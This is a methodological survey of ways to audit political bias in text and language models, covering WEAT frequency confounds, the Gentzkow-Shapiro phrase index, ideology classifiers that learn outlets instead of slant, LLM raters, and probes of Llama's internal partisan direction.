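Agreement with an outside measure can be misleading if both depend on how often certain words occur. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict Anti-black Bias across Regions*, van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues (2022) applied WEAT to 1.12 billion tweets from 214 American metropolitan areas. For each area, they measured whether typically Black names were closer to unpleasant words than typically White names were. The scores correlated at 0.23 with residents' average results on the race Implicit Association Test. Many researchers would have considered the scores validated by this correlation, which barely changed with controls for poverty, education, population density and region.

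But three other correlations had the wrong sign. Anti-Black scores were lower in areas where white survey respondents expressed more racial resentment and opposed affirmative action more strongly, and where housing was more segregated. The researchers then controlled for how often Black names occurred relative to White names. The relationship with implicit bias fell from 0.23 to 0.06, and none of the five relationships tested remained statistically significant. Name frequency explains some of these relationships better than others. The coefficient for segregation was −0.12 both with the ordinary controls and with the control for names, although only the first was significant.

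Van Loon and his co-authors trace the problem to two tendencies. People use positive words more often than negative ones, and embeddings tend to group words of similar frequency. A name that is rare in an area's tweets, as Black names were where few Black Americans lived, can therefore end up near the unpleasant words regardless of what people write about anyone who has it. Similarly, if a newspaper mentions the governing party far more often than the opposition, the opposition's name could end up nearer the unpleasant words.

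Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, isolated the effect of word frequency on similarity by putting all the words of the English Wikipedia in random order. The shuffled text keeps the frequency of every word but has no meaningful contexts, so any two words should on average be equally similar. But frequent words were especially similar to one another with all three algorithms they tried, and similarity depended on frequency in each of 78 combinations of settings. A score of zero is therefore an unsafe baseline, and deciding what counts as politically neutral is a separate problem.

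The researchers then returned to the original Wikipedia and deleted random sentences containing "he" until the word occurred about 10,000 times instead of about 12 million. "She" still occurred more than 3 million times. Because the deletions were random, what Wikipedia said about men had not changed in substance. Yet with GloVe, one of the algorithms, "war" and "battle" now looked more female than "hostess". Tests with "african" and "european", and with "rich" and "poor", produced similar distortions.

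Ethayarajh and his co-authors prove that part of the problem lies in the cosine. They consider a word *w* that has the same relationship to two attribute words, *x* and *y*, in the training text. In an idealised embedding that reproduces the text's word statistics exactly, *w* · *x* then equals *w* · *y*. But WEAT also divides by the lengths of the vectors:

cos(*w*, *x*) − cos(*w*, *y*) = (*w* · *x*) / (‖*w*‖ ‖*x*‖) − (*w* · *y*) / (‖*w*‖ ‖*y*‖)

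Suppose the dot products of *w* with *x* and *y* are both 2, and the vector lengths are 2 for *w*, 4 for *x* and 5 for *y*. The cosines are 0.25 and 0.20, so *w* gets a score of 0.05 although the text favours neither attribute. A vector's length depends on how common its word is, so the error disappears only if *x* and *y* are equally common. "Man" and "woman" are roughly equally common in most text, but lists of positive and negative words may not be. Subtracting one party's scores from the other's removes the error only if it is the same size for both.

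In this proof, the rarer attribute word gets the higher cosine, but in the shuffled Wikipedia the highest similarities were between frequent words. Real embeddings only approximate the ideal one, and each algorithm distorts similarity in its own way. An auditor therefore can't correct a score with a simple formula.

Ethayarajh and his co-authors propose replacing WEAT with the relational inner product association, which multiplies a word's vector by the main direction of the seed pairs and doesn't divide by the word's length. This let them compare associations in the vectors with those in the training text. They found that a common training algorithm exaggerated the gender associations of stereotyped words such as "nurse", though on average it did not make most words more gendered than they were in the text. If the same is true of politics, the words an auditor is most likely to look up may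 be the most exaggerated.

Another option is to skip the vectors and count words directly. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(*x*, *y*) = log [*p*(*x*, *y*) / (*p*(*x*) *p*(*y*))]

*The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics* (2023) compared embedding-based and PMI-based measures on five shuffled copies of Wikipedia. With embeddings, the average male bias of words grew as they became more frequent. With PMI, it was small and roughly constant. But PMI counts only direct co-occurrence and becomes unreliable when two words rarely appear together. It is most useful as a check on embedding results, because a slant that appears in the vectors but not in the counts needs an explanation.

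### The training algorithm

Spliethöver and his co-authors compared four ways of producing word vectors from the same 520,798 articles, published by 47 American news outlets. The first was word2vec, a standard algorithm that gives each word one vector. The second was designed to ignore word frequency. The other two used BERT. One trained it further on the articles and then gave it single words, and the other averaged each word's vectors over all its contexts.

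The WEAT comparisons covered gender, ethnicity and religion. A positive score in the table means that women are associated with family and men with careers, or that Islam is associated with unpleasant words and Christianity with pleasant ones.

| Method | Gender, liberal outlets | Gender, conservative outlets | Religion, liberal outlets | Religion, conservative outlets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | −0.151 | 0.230 | 0.301 | −0.298 |
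| Frequency-agnostic | 0.632 | 0.763 | 1.166 | 1.181 |
| BERT, trained further | 0.275 | 0.671 | 0.873 | 0.442 |
| BERT, averaged | 0.334 | 0.370 | 0.479 | 0.519 |

The researchers drew on psychological research into the attitudes of liberals and conservatives, and rated a method as more accurate the further the conservative outlets' score exceeded the liberal outlets' score. On gender, all four methods scored the conservative outlets higher, by margins from 0.036 to 0.396. On religion, two methods showed almost no difference and the other two found more bias against Islam in the liberal outlets. An auditor's conclusion would therefore have depended on which method they used.

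Some of the disagreement arises because the word2vec vectors were poor. Spliethöver and his co-authors also tested whether their vectors agreed with human judgements of which words are similar, and for word2vec the correlation was close to zero. Its vectors had therefore captured hardly any meaning, and its WEAT scores deserve little weight. The researchers suggest that there was too little text, but that may not be the whole explanation. They had 285,398 liberal articles, while Rozado and al-Gharbi used word2vec with an average of roughly 200,000 articles per outlet and got vectors that did about as well on similar tests as popular ready-made ones.

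The averaged BERT vectors agreed best with human judgements (0.62 to 0.77) but showed almost no difference between liberal and conservative outlets. BERT had learned from much other text, which may have diluted the differences between the two sets of articles. Alternatively, the articles may differ less than the researchers expected. The psychological research concerned what liberals and conservatives believe, and the outlets' articles may not reflect those beliefs to the same degree.

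Word vectors also vary between training runs on the same text, because training usually starts from random numbers. Van Loon and his co-authors averaged five runs for each metropolitan area. Antoniak and Mimno instead trained on 20 random resamples of each collection, which also shows whether a result depends on a few unusual documents.

### Reporting a view and holding it

In Rozado and al-Gharbi's study, a left-leaning outlet associated "illegal" with conservatives. It might have printed many sentences like "Conservatives took illegal donations", or many like "Conservatives want to stop illegal immigration". The first accuses conservatives of a crime and the second reports their position, but both put "illegal" close to "conservatives" and would draw the two words' vectors together. For the same reason, an article that quotes a Democrat calling Republicans corrupt has much the same effect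 as an editorial that calls them corrupt.

Rozado and al-Gharbi's published data show that the vectors depend little on who says what. To respect copyright, they removed common words from the articles and scrambled the rest within stretches of ten words, so that the articles couldn't be read. Vectors trained on the scrambled articles gave similar association scores, even though a person couldn't work out from the text who had accused whom.

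Thorough reporting can look like hostility in association scores. If conservative politicians talk a lot about crime, a liberal newspaper that covers their speeches in detail will often print "conservative" near "murder" and "gang". Quoting the speeches at greater length would make the association stronger, even if the coverage became fairer.

Text in which people speak for themselves is easier to interpret, but its word associations can still be ambiguous. Gordon and colleagues looked up the ten words closest to "immigrant" in politicians' tweets. The Republicans' words included "aliens", "arrested" and "murder", while the Democrats' included "refugees", "undocumented" and "indefinitely". "Indefinitely" may come from protests against detaining immigrants indefinitely, in which case a negative-sounding word would express sympathy.

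An auditor has to return to the articles to separate these cases, because no calculation on the vectors alone can do it. The auditor can draw a random sample of passages in which the two words occur close together, and count how many are in the outlet's own voice and how many quote or paraphrase someone else. The auditor can also delete direct quotations and retrain the vectors. If "illegal" then moves away from "conservatives", quotation probably caused much of the link.

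### Comparing scores with readers' impressions

Reading passages is less informative when an association is indirect and the two words never appear together. An experiment in *Associations Measured = Stereotypes Conveyed?* used sentences about Italians to test whether readers notice such associations. The researchers looked for pairs of sentences in German news that were linked by a shared word. For example, one sentence might mention an Italian actor and another might call an actor's performance admirable. They prepared 347 pairs each for admiration, fear and neither. Too few suitable sentences connected Italians with fear, so they took some about Spaniards and changed the nationality.

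They then removed all other mentions of Italians from the news collection, inserted one set of sentences at a time, and trained the vectors 100 times on each version. The median score leaned towards admiration for the first set and towards fear for the second, and the neutral set's median fell between them. Scores varied enough between runs that the neutral and admiration sets overlapped, so a single run could have put those two in the wrong order.

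Next, 1,937 people each read 50 of the sentences and rated the portrayal of Italians. The set they read explained about 20% of the variation in their ratings of how positive the portrayal was, 21% for admiration and 16% for fear. The researchers had designed the study to detect effects as small as 2%. Most of their preregistered predictions were correct. The one exception was that readers of the admiring sentences perceived no less fear than readers of the neutral ones. The ratings also matched an unplanned detail of the scores, in which the neutral set was closer to admiration than to fear.

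This is stronger evidence than a correlation between newspapers, because the researchers changed the text and observed both the scores and the readers. However, the fear sentences contained explicit words for fear and the neutral sentences did not, so readers may have responded to the general tone instead of the indirect link to Italians. A control group that read the same emotional sentences without the linking words would help show which they responded to.

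The experiment supports the order of the three sets, but an auditor can't use it to work out how much more hostile a newspaper seems to readers when its score doubles. The researchers chose Italians because German news portrayed them in a fairly balanced way, which should make readers' impressions easier to change. Most people already have firm opinions about political parties, so a political version would need to use party names and report the results separately for each party's supporters. The researchers recommend validating every new application.

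### A checklist for auditors

1. Calculate the score with several seed lists, preferably by different people and with different kinds of words, and publish every list with its result. If the sign depends on the list, the text doesn't support a claim about direction.
2. Count how often each seed word occurs. Replace the party names with non-political words of similar frequency, and separately repeat the original test on shuffled text. If either control gives a score about as large as the real one, frequency could explain the result.
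3. Retrain on the same text and on random resamples of it, then try a second algorithm, and report the spread. This can be slow: the main analysis in the German experiment took seven days of computing.
4. Choose an outside criterion before seeing the scores, such as readers' impressions or human ratings of the outlets. Use more than one if possible, and check that the agreement survives a control for word frequency.

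## Training and checking an ideology classifier

An ideology classifier learns from labelled examples, such as speeches by politicians whose party is known, so it needs no seed words. However, it will use any feature of the text that predicts the labels, including features unrelated to politics.

### Placing newspapers by their phrases

Gentzkow and Shapiro's newspaper index is an early example, although it gives each paper a position on a scale instead of a category. They started with all the two- and three-word phrases in the 2005 *Congressional Record*, the transcript of debates in Congress. They dropped phrases that newspapers hardly ever print, such as "yield the remainder of my time", and very common ones such as "third quarter". For each remaining phrase they computed a chi-squared statistic:

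χ² = (*rD* − *dR*)² / [(*r* + *d*)(*r* + *R*)(*d* + *D*)(*R* + *D*)]

Here *r* and *d* are the numbers of times Republicans and Democrats used the phrase, and *R* and *D* are the numbers of times they used all other phrases of the same length. The statistic is high when the parties use a phrase at clearly different rates. A ratio of Republican to Democratic uses would have favoured phrases that one Republican said once and no Democrat said.

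The index uses the 500 highest-scoring phrases of each length. Some reflect deliberate party strategy. In 2005 the Republican consultant Frank Luntz told candidates to call a proposed pension reform "personal accounts" and never "private accounts", and the two phrases appear on opposite sides of the list. Others have less to do with ideology, such as "Grand Ole Opry", a country music show, which is on the Republican side.

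Gentzkow and Shapiro then fitted a line for each phrase across the members of Congress:

*f* = *a* + *by*

In this equation, *f* is the phrase's share of a member's uses of all 1,000 phrases, and *y* is the member's ideology, measured by George W. Bush's share of the 2004 vote in the member's district or state. The slope *b* is positive if members from more Republican places use the phrase more. For a newspaper, *f* is known and *y* is not, so the last step reverses the relationship and finds the *y* that best fits the paper's phrases:

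*ŷ* = Σ *b*(*f* − *a*) / Σ *b*²

The sums run over all the phrases, and a phrase with a slope of zero has no effect.

The two names for the tax on inheritances make a small worked example. Suppose that each party is a single speaker, with *y* = 0 for Democrats and *y* = 1 for Republicans. "Death tax" made up 35 of the Democrats' 230 uses of the two names, or 0.152, and 365 of the Republicans' 411, or 0.888. That gives *a* = 0.152 and *b* = 0.736. For "estate tax", *a* is 0.848 and *b* is −0.736. The *Washington Post* used "estate tax" 13.7 times as often as "death tax", so its shares were 0.932 and 0.068:

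*ŷ* = [0.736 × (0.068 − 0.152) − 0.736 × (0.932 − 0.848)] / (0.736² + 0.736²) ≈ −0.11

The *Washington Times* used "estate tax" only 1.3 times as often, which gives 0.38. The two papers are in the expected order, but the conservative *Washington Times* is closer to the Democrats than to the Republicans, probably because "estate tax" is also the ordinary name for the tax, which a reporter of any leaning might use. One such phrase matters less when the measure uses 1,000 phrases.

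When Gentzkow and Shapiro applied the full method to members of Congress, the estimates correlated at 0.61 with the members' ideology. Squaring 0.61 gives 0.37, so if the newspaper scores are equally noisy, about 63% of their variation is noise. The index also correlated at 0.40 with readers' ratings of newspapers on the website Mondo Times, though most papers had few ratings and the readers were judging opinion pages as well as news. Researchers can use an index this noisy to find patterns across hundreds of newspapers, but it is weak evidence about any one of them.

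The method is still in use. Wang, Anbudurai and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse*, rebuilt the phrase list from the 2021 *Congressional Record* and used it to score millions of comments in Reddit's largest political forum. The new Republican phrases included "gas prices" and "voter ID laws", and the Democratic ones again included "African American", which had distorted the *Chicago Defender*'s score. The scores agreed only modestly with those of seven neural classifiers. All seven correlations were statistically significant, but with so many comments even a very weak correlation would be. The shortness of the comments may explain some of the disagreement. They averaged 34 words, whereas the average newspaper in the 2005 study used the listed phrases more than 13,000 times a year.

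### Rare phrases and chance

Chance can make two parties' language look different even when it isn't. Gentzkow, Shapiro and Taddy (2019), in *Measuring Group Differences in High-Dimensional Choices*, ran into this problem when they measured how partisan speech in Congress had been from 1873 to 2016. They imagined a listener who hears a single phrase and has to guess the speaker's party. If the phrase makes up a share *q*ᴿ of Republican speech and *q*ᴰ of Democratic speech, a listener with no prior opinion should believe that the speaker is a Republican with probability

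ρ = *q*ᴿ / (*q*ᴿ + *q*ᴰ)

Partisanship is the probability that the listener gives, on average, to the speaker's true party:

π = ½ Σ *q*ᴿρ + ½ Σ *q*ᴰ(1 − ρ)

It is 0.5 if the parties speak identically and 1 if they have no phrases in common.

Researchers have to estimate the true shares from counts. If both parties are equally likely to use a phrase and it occurs three times, there is a one in four chance that all three uses come from the same party, which makes the phrase look perfectly partisan. The data contained 508,352 different phrases, many of them rare in any one session of Congress. The errors don't cancel out, because a chance difference in either direction makes the parties look further apart.

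Gentzkow and colleagues measured this bias by randomly assigning speakers to parties and repeating the calculation. The true value of π is then 0.5, so any estimate above that is an error. They also developed two corrections. One scores each speaker's phrases using ρ values calculated only from other people's speech, so a speaker's own habits can't count as evidence of their party. The other, which they preferred, shrinks each phrase's party difference towards zero unless the data strongly support a difference. It also adjusts for characteristics such as a speaker's home state, since regional vocabulary could otherwise be mistaken for party language.

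With the preferred correction, the chance of correctly guessing a speaker's party from a one-minute speech was 54% in 1873–1875, only 57% in 1989–1990, and 73% by 2007–2009. Without the corrections, partisanship seemed to be no higher in recent years than in the past.

Machine-learning classifiers can also show partisanship where there is none. Gentzkow and colleagues describe a study by Peterson and Spirling that measured partisanship in the British House of Commons by how accurately several algorithms could predict a speaker's party. When the data were randomised so that speech had no connection with party, the measure still showed partisanship, and the amount varied over time. An auditor should therefore also train the classifier on shuffled labels and compare the real result with that baseline instead of with 50%.

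### What the labels teach

Neural classifiers don't need a list of phrases, because they turn a whole passage into vectors and learn which patterns predict the label. In 2014, Iyyer and colleagues applied recursive neural networks, which build a sentence's vector from its words and phrases, to congressional debates and a collection of ideological books. Yan, Lavoie and Das point out in *The Perils of Classifying Political Orientation From Text* that the 2014 study reported accuracy only on held-out parts of the same collections. Such a test can't show whether a classifier has learned ideology or some other feature that correlates with the labels.

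The easiest label to obtain is the speaker's party, which is a matter of public record. But parties differ in their parliamentary roles as well as their beliefs. *Automating Political Bias Prediction* (Biessmann, 2016) describes earlier experiments by Hirst and colleagues, who found that a classifier trained on parliamentary speeches relied on the language of attack and defence instead of ideological vocabulary. Such a classifier would separate government from opposition, and might reverse its party labels after an election in which the parties swapped roles.

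Researchers often label each news article with its outlet's rating. This produces large datasets, but a classifier can score well on them by recognising the outlet rather than the slant. A 2019 competition to detect extremely partisan news offered 754,000 articles labelled this way and 1,273 labelled by hand. *We Can Detect Your Bias* (Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues, 2020) reports that all the top systems did best without using the larger set.

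A human judgement of each article comes closest to measuring the slant of its text. Baly and colleagues used 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, and AllSides had labelled each article as left, centre or right. According to *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?* (2026), which compares language models' labels with AllSides labels on 9,830 articles, in-house experts assign the AllSides labels through several rounds of review. Only 3.1% of the labels in Baly and colleagues' data differed from the outlet's rating. Perhaps most outlets are consistent, or perhaps knowing the outlet influenced the reviewers. Either way, a classifier that only recognised the outlet and assigned its rating to every article would match almost all of the labels.

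### Testing on unseen outlets

Baly and colleagues tested for this by training classifiers on two sets of articles and evaluating them on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. One training set included other articles from those 12 outlets, and the other included none. The researchers had already removed authors' and outlets' names from the text. The table gives the accuracy of BERT and of an LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads a text word by word.

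| Method | Test outlets seen in training | Test outlets not seen |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 66.2% | 32.3% |
| BERT | 79.8% | 36.8% |
| Always choosing the most common label | 41.7% | 41.7% |

On outlets they had not been trained on, both classifiers did worse than a rule that ignores the article. The training set for this test had about 23,000 articles instead of 27,000, but that is unlikely to explain such a large drop. When Baly and colleagues trained BERT to identify an article's outlet instead of its ideology, it was correct about 80% of the time across 73 outlets.

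They tried two ways of discouraging BERT from relying on the outlet. In the first, a second classifier tried to identify the outlet from BERT's vectors, and training penalised BERT when it succeeded. Accuracy on unseen outlets rose to 46.2%. The second used sets of three articles: an anchor *a*, an article *p* with the same ideology from a different outlet, and an article *n* with a different ideology from the anchor's own outlet. Training minimised

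*L* = max(*D*(*a*, *p*) − *D*(*a*, *n*) + ε, 0)

where *D* is the distance between two articles' vectors and ε is a margin. This moves articles together by ideology and apart within an outlet, and it raised accuracy to 51.4%. The method has a built-in limit, however. Since *a* and *n* share an outlet but not a label, every set must contain one of the few articles whose label differs from the outlet's rating. The 35,017 sets therefore reused at most about a thousand such articles.

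Adding information from the profiles of the outlet's Twitter followers raised accuracy to 72.0%, but the profiles alone gave 62.7%. Using follower profiles could help a news app sort its sources, but it is a poor way to measure the slant of an article. Two outlets that printed the same article could get different labels because they have different followers.

With only 12 test outlets, the exact figures could depend on which ones the researchers chose. *Learning Unbiased News Article Representations* (2023) repeated the comparison with 37,554 articles from 389 websites and found a smaller drop, from 0.749 to 0.516. Even a split by outlet can put one company's articles in both the training and test sets if the company appears under two names. *Disentangling Structure and Style* (2023) therefore merged entries such as "CNN" and "CNN (Web News)" before splitting the data.

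Events can also leak between training and test articles. If most of the training articles that mention a detail of a scandal come from the left, a classifier can use that detail to label other articles about the same scandal, but the detail won't help with the next scandal. *Detecting Media Bias in News Articles using Gaussian Bias Distributions* (2020) tested classifiers with and without shared events, because clues to slant that don't depend on the event are subtle and rare. Baly and colleagues' split by outlet doesn't rule out this shortcut, since nearly all their topics appear in the training data, but the risk is lower than usual because AllSides selects coverage of each topic from the left, centre and right.

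### From Congress to websites and wikis

Applying a classifier to a different kind of text is a bigger change than applying it to a different outlet. Yan and colleagues collected speeches from Congress, articles from the left-leaning website Salon and the right-leaning Townhall, and pages from two online encyclopaedias, the liberal RationalWiki and the conservative Conservapedia. They trained a classifier on the two-word phrases in each collection and tested it on all three, always with texts from the same year. Each score in the table is the probability that the classifier rates a random conservative text as more conservative than a random liberal one, so guessing would score 0.5.

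| Trained on | Tested on Congress | Tested on Salon and Townhall | Tested on the wikis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.49 |
| Salon and Townhall | 0.59 | 0.92 | 0.51 |
| The wikis | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.85 |

Every classifier did well on its own kind of text, but most did little better than guessing on other kinds. A technique for adapting classifiers to new text raised the best transfer score only from 0.67 to 0.69. Scores also fell over time. A classifier trained on Salon and Townhall articles from 2006 scored 0.87 on articles from 2007 and progressively lower on later articles.

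Yan and colleagues also used the three classifiers to rank 500 Wikipedia administrators by the text they had added to articles on American politics. The three rankings had almost no correlation. The classifier trained on Congress ranked one administrator as the most liberal, while the other two ranked that person 282nd and 487th. Wikipedia requires neutral writing, so there may have been little slant to find. Each classifier still produced a complete ranking, which an auditor could have mistaken for a real finding.

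To find out why transfer failed, Yan and colleagues added speeches from Congress to the training data for Salon and Townhall. If the two sets of labels marked the same difference, the speeches should have helped, or at least not hurt. The speeches never improved accuracy, and reduced it once the training data included at least 10% of the website articles. The researchers conclude that the difference between Salon and Townhall is not the same as the difference between Democrats and Republicans. Part of the difference between the websites is probably house style, since there was only one website on each side. We therefore can't infer from the high score of 0.92 how well the classifier would separate liberal from conservative journalism in general.

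The failure varied by topic. In *The Congressional Classification Challenge*, Yan, Das and colleagues sorted the speeches and website articles into 40 topics and trained a separate classifier for each. Classifiers trained on speeches scored 0.82 on the websites for the five topics that were easiest to classify within Congress, and 0.64 for the five hardest. The easy topics included health care, climate change and foreign policy, while abortion was among the hard ones. An auditor can identify the easy topics in advance using only the labelled speeches.

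Transfer in the other direction was much worse, even on the easiest topics. One reason may be that political language tends to spread from Congress to the media. New three-word phrases that appeared in both collections typically reached the websites about six days after Congress. This supports Gentzkow and Shapiro's decision to measure newspapers with phrases from Congress. It also means that the shared-markers assumption can hold for some pairs of sources but not others, so an auditor has to test each pair.

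### Length and register

Biessmann trained a classifier to identify the party behind speeches in the German parliament. With five parties, it was right about 63% of the time on held-out speeches, but only 31% of the time on sentences from the same parties' manifestos. Half of those sentences had 12 words or fewer. When he joined the sentences on each broad topic into longer texts, the results for some parties became almost perfect. Some of the errors therefore occurred because the texts were short, rather than because manifestos differ from speeches.

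Length was only part of the problem. A classifier trained on speeches from the parliament elected in 2013 assigned every topic in the Green manifesto to one of the governing parties. Biessmann suggests that the government had adopted Green policies. Or the classifier may have learned how governments and oppositions speak. The Greens were in opposition, where parties often criticise, but a manifesto presents a party's own plans, much as ministers' speeches do.

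Register, the style of a text as distinct from its content, also affects how much opinion each sentence contains. Saligrama (2019), in *KnowBias*, trained a classifier on about 150,000 tweets by 28 politicians and media figures. It did well on tweets but poorly on long articles, where political opinions are mixed with neutral description. To test this explanation, Saligrama added between one and five neutral sentences to each test tweet, and accuracy fell as the number grew. Filtering out neutral sentences before classification brought accuracy on articles to 75%. The filter's training examples of neutral text were ordinary tweets, such as one praising a singer's voice, so it may be better at removing sentences about other subjects than impartial sentences about politics.

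Cohen and Ruths, in *Classifying Political Orientation on Twitter*, found that the way studies chose their test users had made reported accuracy nearly 30% higher than researchers could expect for general users.

### Confidence is not extremism

Many classifiers report a probability, and readers may take a text scored "95% Republican" to be more right-wing than one scored "70% Republican". Yan and colleagues tested this reading on members of the House of Representatives from 2013 and 2014. They combined each member's speeches and predicted the member's party with a classifier trained on the other members. This classifier scored 0.94 on the same scale as before. A classifier trained on speeches and tested on members' press releases scored 0.99. However, many of the same people were in both sets, so local place names may have helped.

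Within each party, however, the probabilities were only weakly related to how conservative or liberal a member's voting record was. The probabilities for a member's speeches were also only weakly related to those for the same member's press releases. A moderate who repeats the party's slogans can get a higher probability than a hardliner who uses unusual language. An auditor can use such a classifier to judge which party a text resembles, but needs separate evidence to judge how extreme the text is.

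### Language models as raters

Researchers now often skip training a classifier and ask a large language model to rate a text's slant. In *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news* (2026), five models rated 250 television news segments that people had also rated. Three closed models, including GPT-4o and Grok 4.1 Fast, had R² values of about 0.82 to 0.84, where 1 would mean that the model's ratings accounted for all the variation in the human ratings. Two open models reached about 0.75. The closed models performed similarly even though earlier research had reported different political biases in them. This is encouraging, but R² often comes from a fitted line, and if it does here, it won't show whether a model places every segment a little too far to the left.

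Another 2026 study, *Engagement vs. Commitment*, tested three models on 99 articles that a human expert had selected from one left-leaning and one right-leaning outlet. The study's own trained classifier had never seen either outlet. Each model agreed with the expert more than 97% of the time. However, articles selected this way include few of the mild or mixed cases that make slant hard to judge, and a model could have done just as well by recognising the outlets.

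*Left, Right, or Center?* (2026) set a harder task, with 12,000 political articles balanced across the three labels. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, followed closely by GPT-5, but all the closed models labelled too many articles "centre", so an auditor who relied on them would tend to underestimate slant. Most of the commercial models also largely agreed with one another. They may be making the same mistakes, so agreement between several models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent human raters.

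Language models are also difficult to test on unseen sources. Baly and colleagues could remove an outlet from BERT's labelled training data, but a commercial model's training data probably includes articles from every large news site, along with commentary on their politics. An auditor can reduce the problem by using articles published after the model's training ended and by removing the outlet's name. The auditor can also attach a different outlet's name to the same article. If the rating changes, it depends on the source as well as the text.

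Scoring ideology with a language model poses a further problem when the audit is of a language model or of text that one wrote. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) compares articles about politicians in Wikipedia and in Grokipedia, an encyclopaedia written by xAI's models. The paper rejects ideology scores from language models as circular, because the models' own biases would help define the categories used to measure bias. Instead, it gives each of 1,394 politicians the scores that human experts had assigned to the politician's party on nine dimensions, such as support for democratic norms. This avoids the circularity, but politicians who dissent from their party get the same scores as its leaders.

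## Applying association tests to the model itself

Auditors can test a language model's political associations without asking it about politics. They can measure the model's internal vectors, much as WEAT measures the vectors of a newspaper's vocabulary, or they can give the model two party names and a list of words and ask it to pair them. Only the second method works on most commercial chatbots, because their developers keep the internal vectors private. Both methods show what the model associates with each party, but auditors need separate evidence that these associations affect the answers people receive.

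### One word, many vectors

A language model starts with a fixed vector for each token, and every layer mixes in information from other words in the passage. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, and each produces 4,096 numbers for every token. One occurrence of "conservative" therefore has at least 32 vectors, and the next occurrence has a different set. An auditor has to choose a sentence and a layer before calculating a cosine similarity.

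The result can depend on which layer is tested. Tam trained a separate probe on each layer to distinguish Republican from Democratic tweets. Probes on the first few layers did only slightly better than chance, and performance levelled off around the fourteenth layer. An association test on an early layer could therefore miss a strong partisan association in the middle layers.

BERT computes a word's vector using the words on both sides of it, but models such as Llama process text from left to right, so a word's vector can reflect only that word and the ones before it. In "Republicans are honest", Llama's vector for "Republicans" contains no information from "honest".

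May, Wang and colleagues extended the test from words to sentences in *On Measuring Social Biases in Sentence Encoders* (2019). Their Sentence Encoder Association Test puts each word into a template that adds little meaning, such as "This is a ...", takes one vector for the whole sentence and applies the WEAT formula. A political version could compare "This is a Republican" and "This is a Democrat" with sentences containing positive and negative words. The templates hold the context constant, but people seldom write such sentences, so the result may not apply to ordinary text. May and colleagues also found that the test's assumptions do not hold for every kind of sentence vector.

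Guo and Caliskan took the opposite approach in 2021 with the Contextualized Embedding Association Test, which draws random sentences containing each word from a large collection, calculates an effect size from the word vectors in those sentences, and repeats this many times. Suppose three samples give effect sizes of 0.9, 0.4 and −0.4. The average is 0.3, but the association reversed in one sample, which a single template would have hidden. The result still depends on the collection. "Republicans" is likely to get different vectors in comments from a conservative forum than in encyclopaedia articles, so the auditor must again assume that the collection is representative.

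### Association scores and biased systems

Much research on reducing bias has assumed that a system built on less biased vectors will behave with less bias. In *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020), Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues tested this assumption with ordinary word embeddings. They used each embedding in a system that either detected hate speech or worked out whom a pronoun referred to. They measured how much worse the system did for one group than another, for example when "she" referred to someone in a stereotypically male job.

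They made the embeddings more or less biased in two ways. In the first, they removed some of the sentences that supported a stereotype, or some that went against it, from the training text. In the second, they moved the vectors of stereotypical pairs, such as "she" and "housekeeper", closer together or further apart. After each change they recalculated the WEAT score and tested the system again. If WEAT predicted biased behaviour, the score and the system's measured bias should have risen and fallen together.

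Across hundreds of trained models, no correlation between WEAT scores and bias in the finished system held for every task, language and training algorithm. The correlation was moderately positive for pronouns with one algorithm, absent with another, and negative in some of the hate-speech tests. The researchers recommend testing the finished system directly, although they still consider WEAT a good way to describe human text. Vectors trained on a newspaper come from the same text people read, whereas a model's vectors are an intermediate step, and later steps can cancel or amplify the associations they contain.

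The word lists may explain some of the failures. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, point out that one of the WEAT tests concerned school subjects, while the pronoun task concerned occupations. A model could easily have one stereotype without the other. When they repeated the comparison with words from the task's own data, such as the occupations in the pronoun sentences, they found moderate to high correlations for some measures of biased behaviour, but little or none for others.

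Matching the test words to the task therefore helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the scores will be linked to the model's output. An auditor who wants to know how a chatbot summarises tax bills could take the test words from such summaries, but would still have to compare the scores with the summaries. Neither study included political parties or systems that write text.

### A partisan direction inside Llama

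In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam compared a partisan score from inside Llama 3.1 8B with the text the model wrote. The score comes from the linear probe that Tam trained on congressional tweets at the model's eighteenth layer. The probe is a logistic regression, which finds the weights that best separate Republican from Democratic authors. Together the weights form a direction *ω̂*, and a text with activations *h* gets the score

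*s* = *h* · *ω̂*

With only two activations, (0.5, 0.2), and weights of (0.6, −0.8), the score would be 0.30 − 0.16 = 0.14, on the Republican side.

The probe's AUC, its success rate with pairs of tweets, was 0.935 in cross-validation, which tests each part of the data with a probe trained on the rest. If the tweets were split at random, the same politicians' tweets would have been in both the training and test data, and the probe may have learned some of their personal habits along with party language. Testing the probe on politicians whose tweets were all left out of training would check for this, as Baly and colleagues did with news outlets.

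Tam also tried a simple political axis, subtracting the average Democratic activations from the average Republican ones. Its AUC was only 0.715. Tam takes the gap between this axis and the trained probe as a sign that partisanship occupies several dimensions. But the trained probe is also a single direction, so another explanation is that topic and style distort the averages and the regression corrects for that distortion. In either case, an auditor who applies the subtraction method used for word embeddings could miss much of the partisan information in a model.

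Tam gave the base and instruction-tuned models 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, history, science and everyday matters such as cooking a steak. The base model's scores ranged from −0.500 for "The ACLU fights for", about a civil liberties group, to 1.253 for "The Heritage Foundation promotes". The instruction-tuned model's scores ranged only from −0.011 to 0.388. Their average of 0.169 is puzzling because it falls on the Republican side even though the answers were balanced.

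Almost all of the instruction-tuned model's scores were positive, whether the subject was abortion, science or cooking. A partisan slant would be unlikely to affect all of these, which suggests that the offset has some other cause.

### Why balanced answers had Republican scores

To look for that cause, Tam trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a small number of recurring patterns called features. This one learned 32,768 features from the tweets and could use 64 at a time. It treats any set of activations as a constant *b*, plus the active features, plus an error *ε*. The score is a weighted sum, so it splits in the same way:

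*h* · *ω̂* = *b* · *ω̂* + Σ *zᵢ*(*dᵢ* · *ω̂*) + *ε* · *ω̂*

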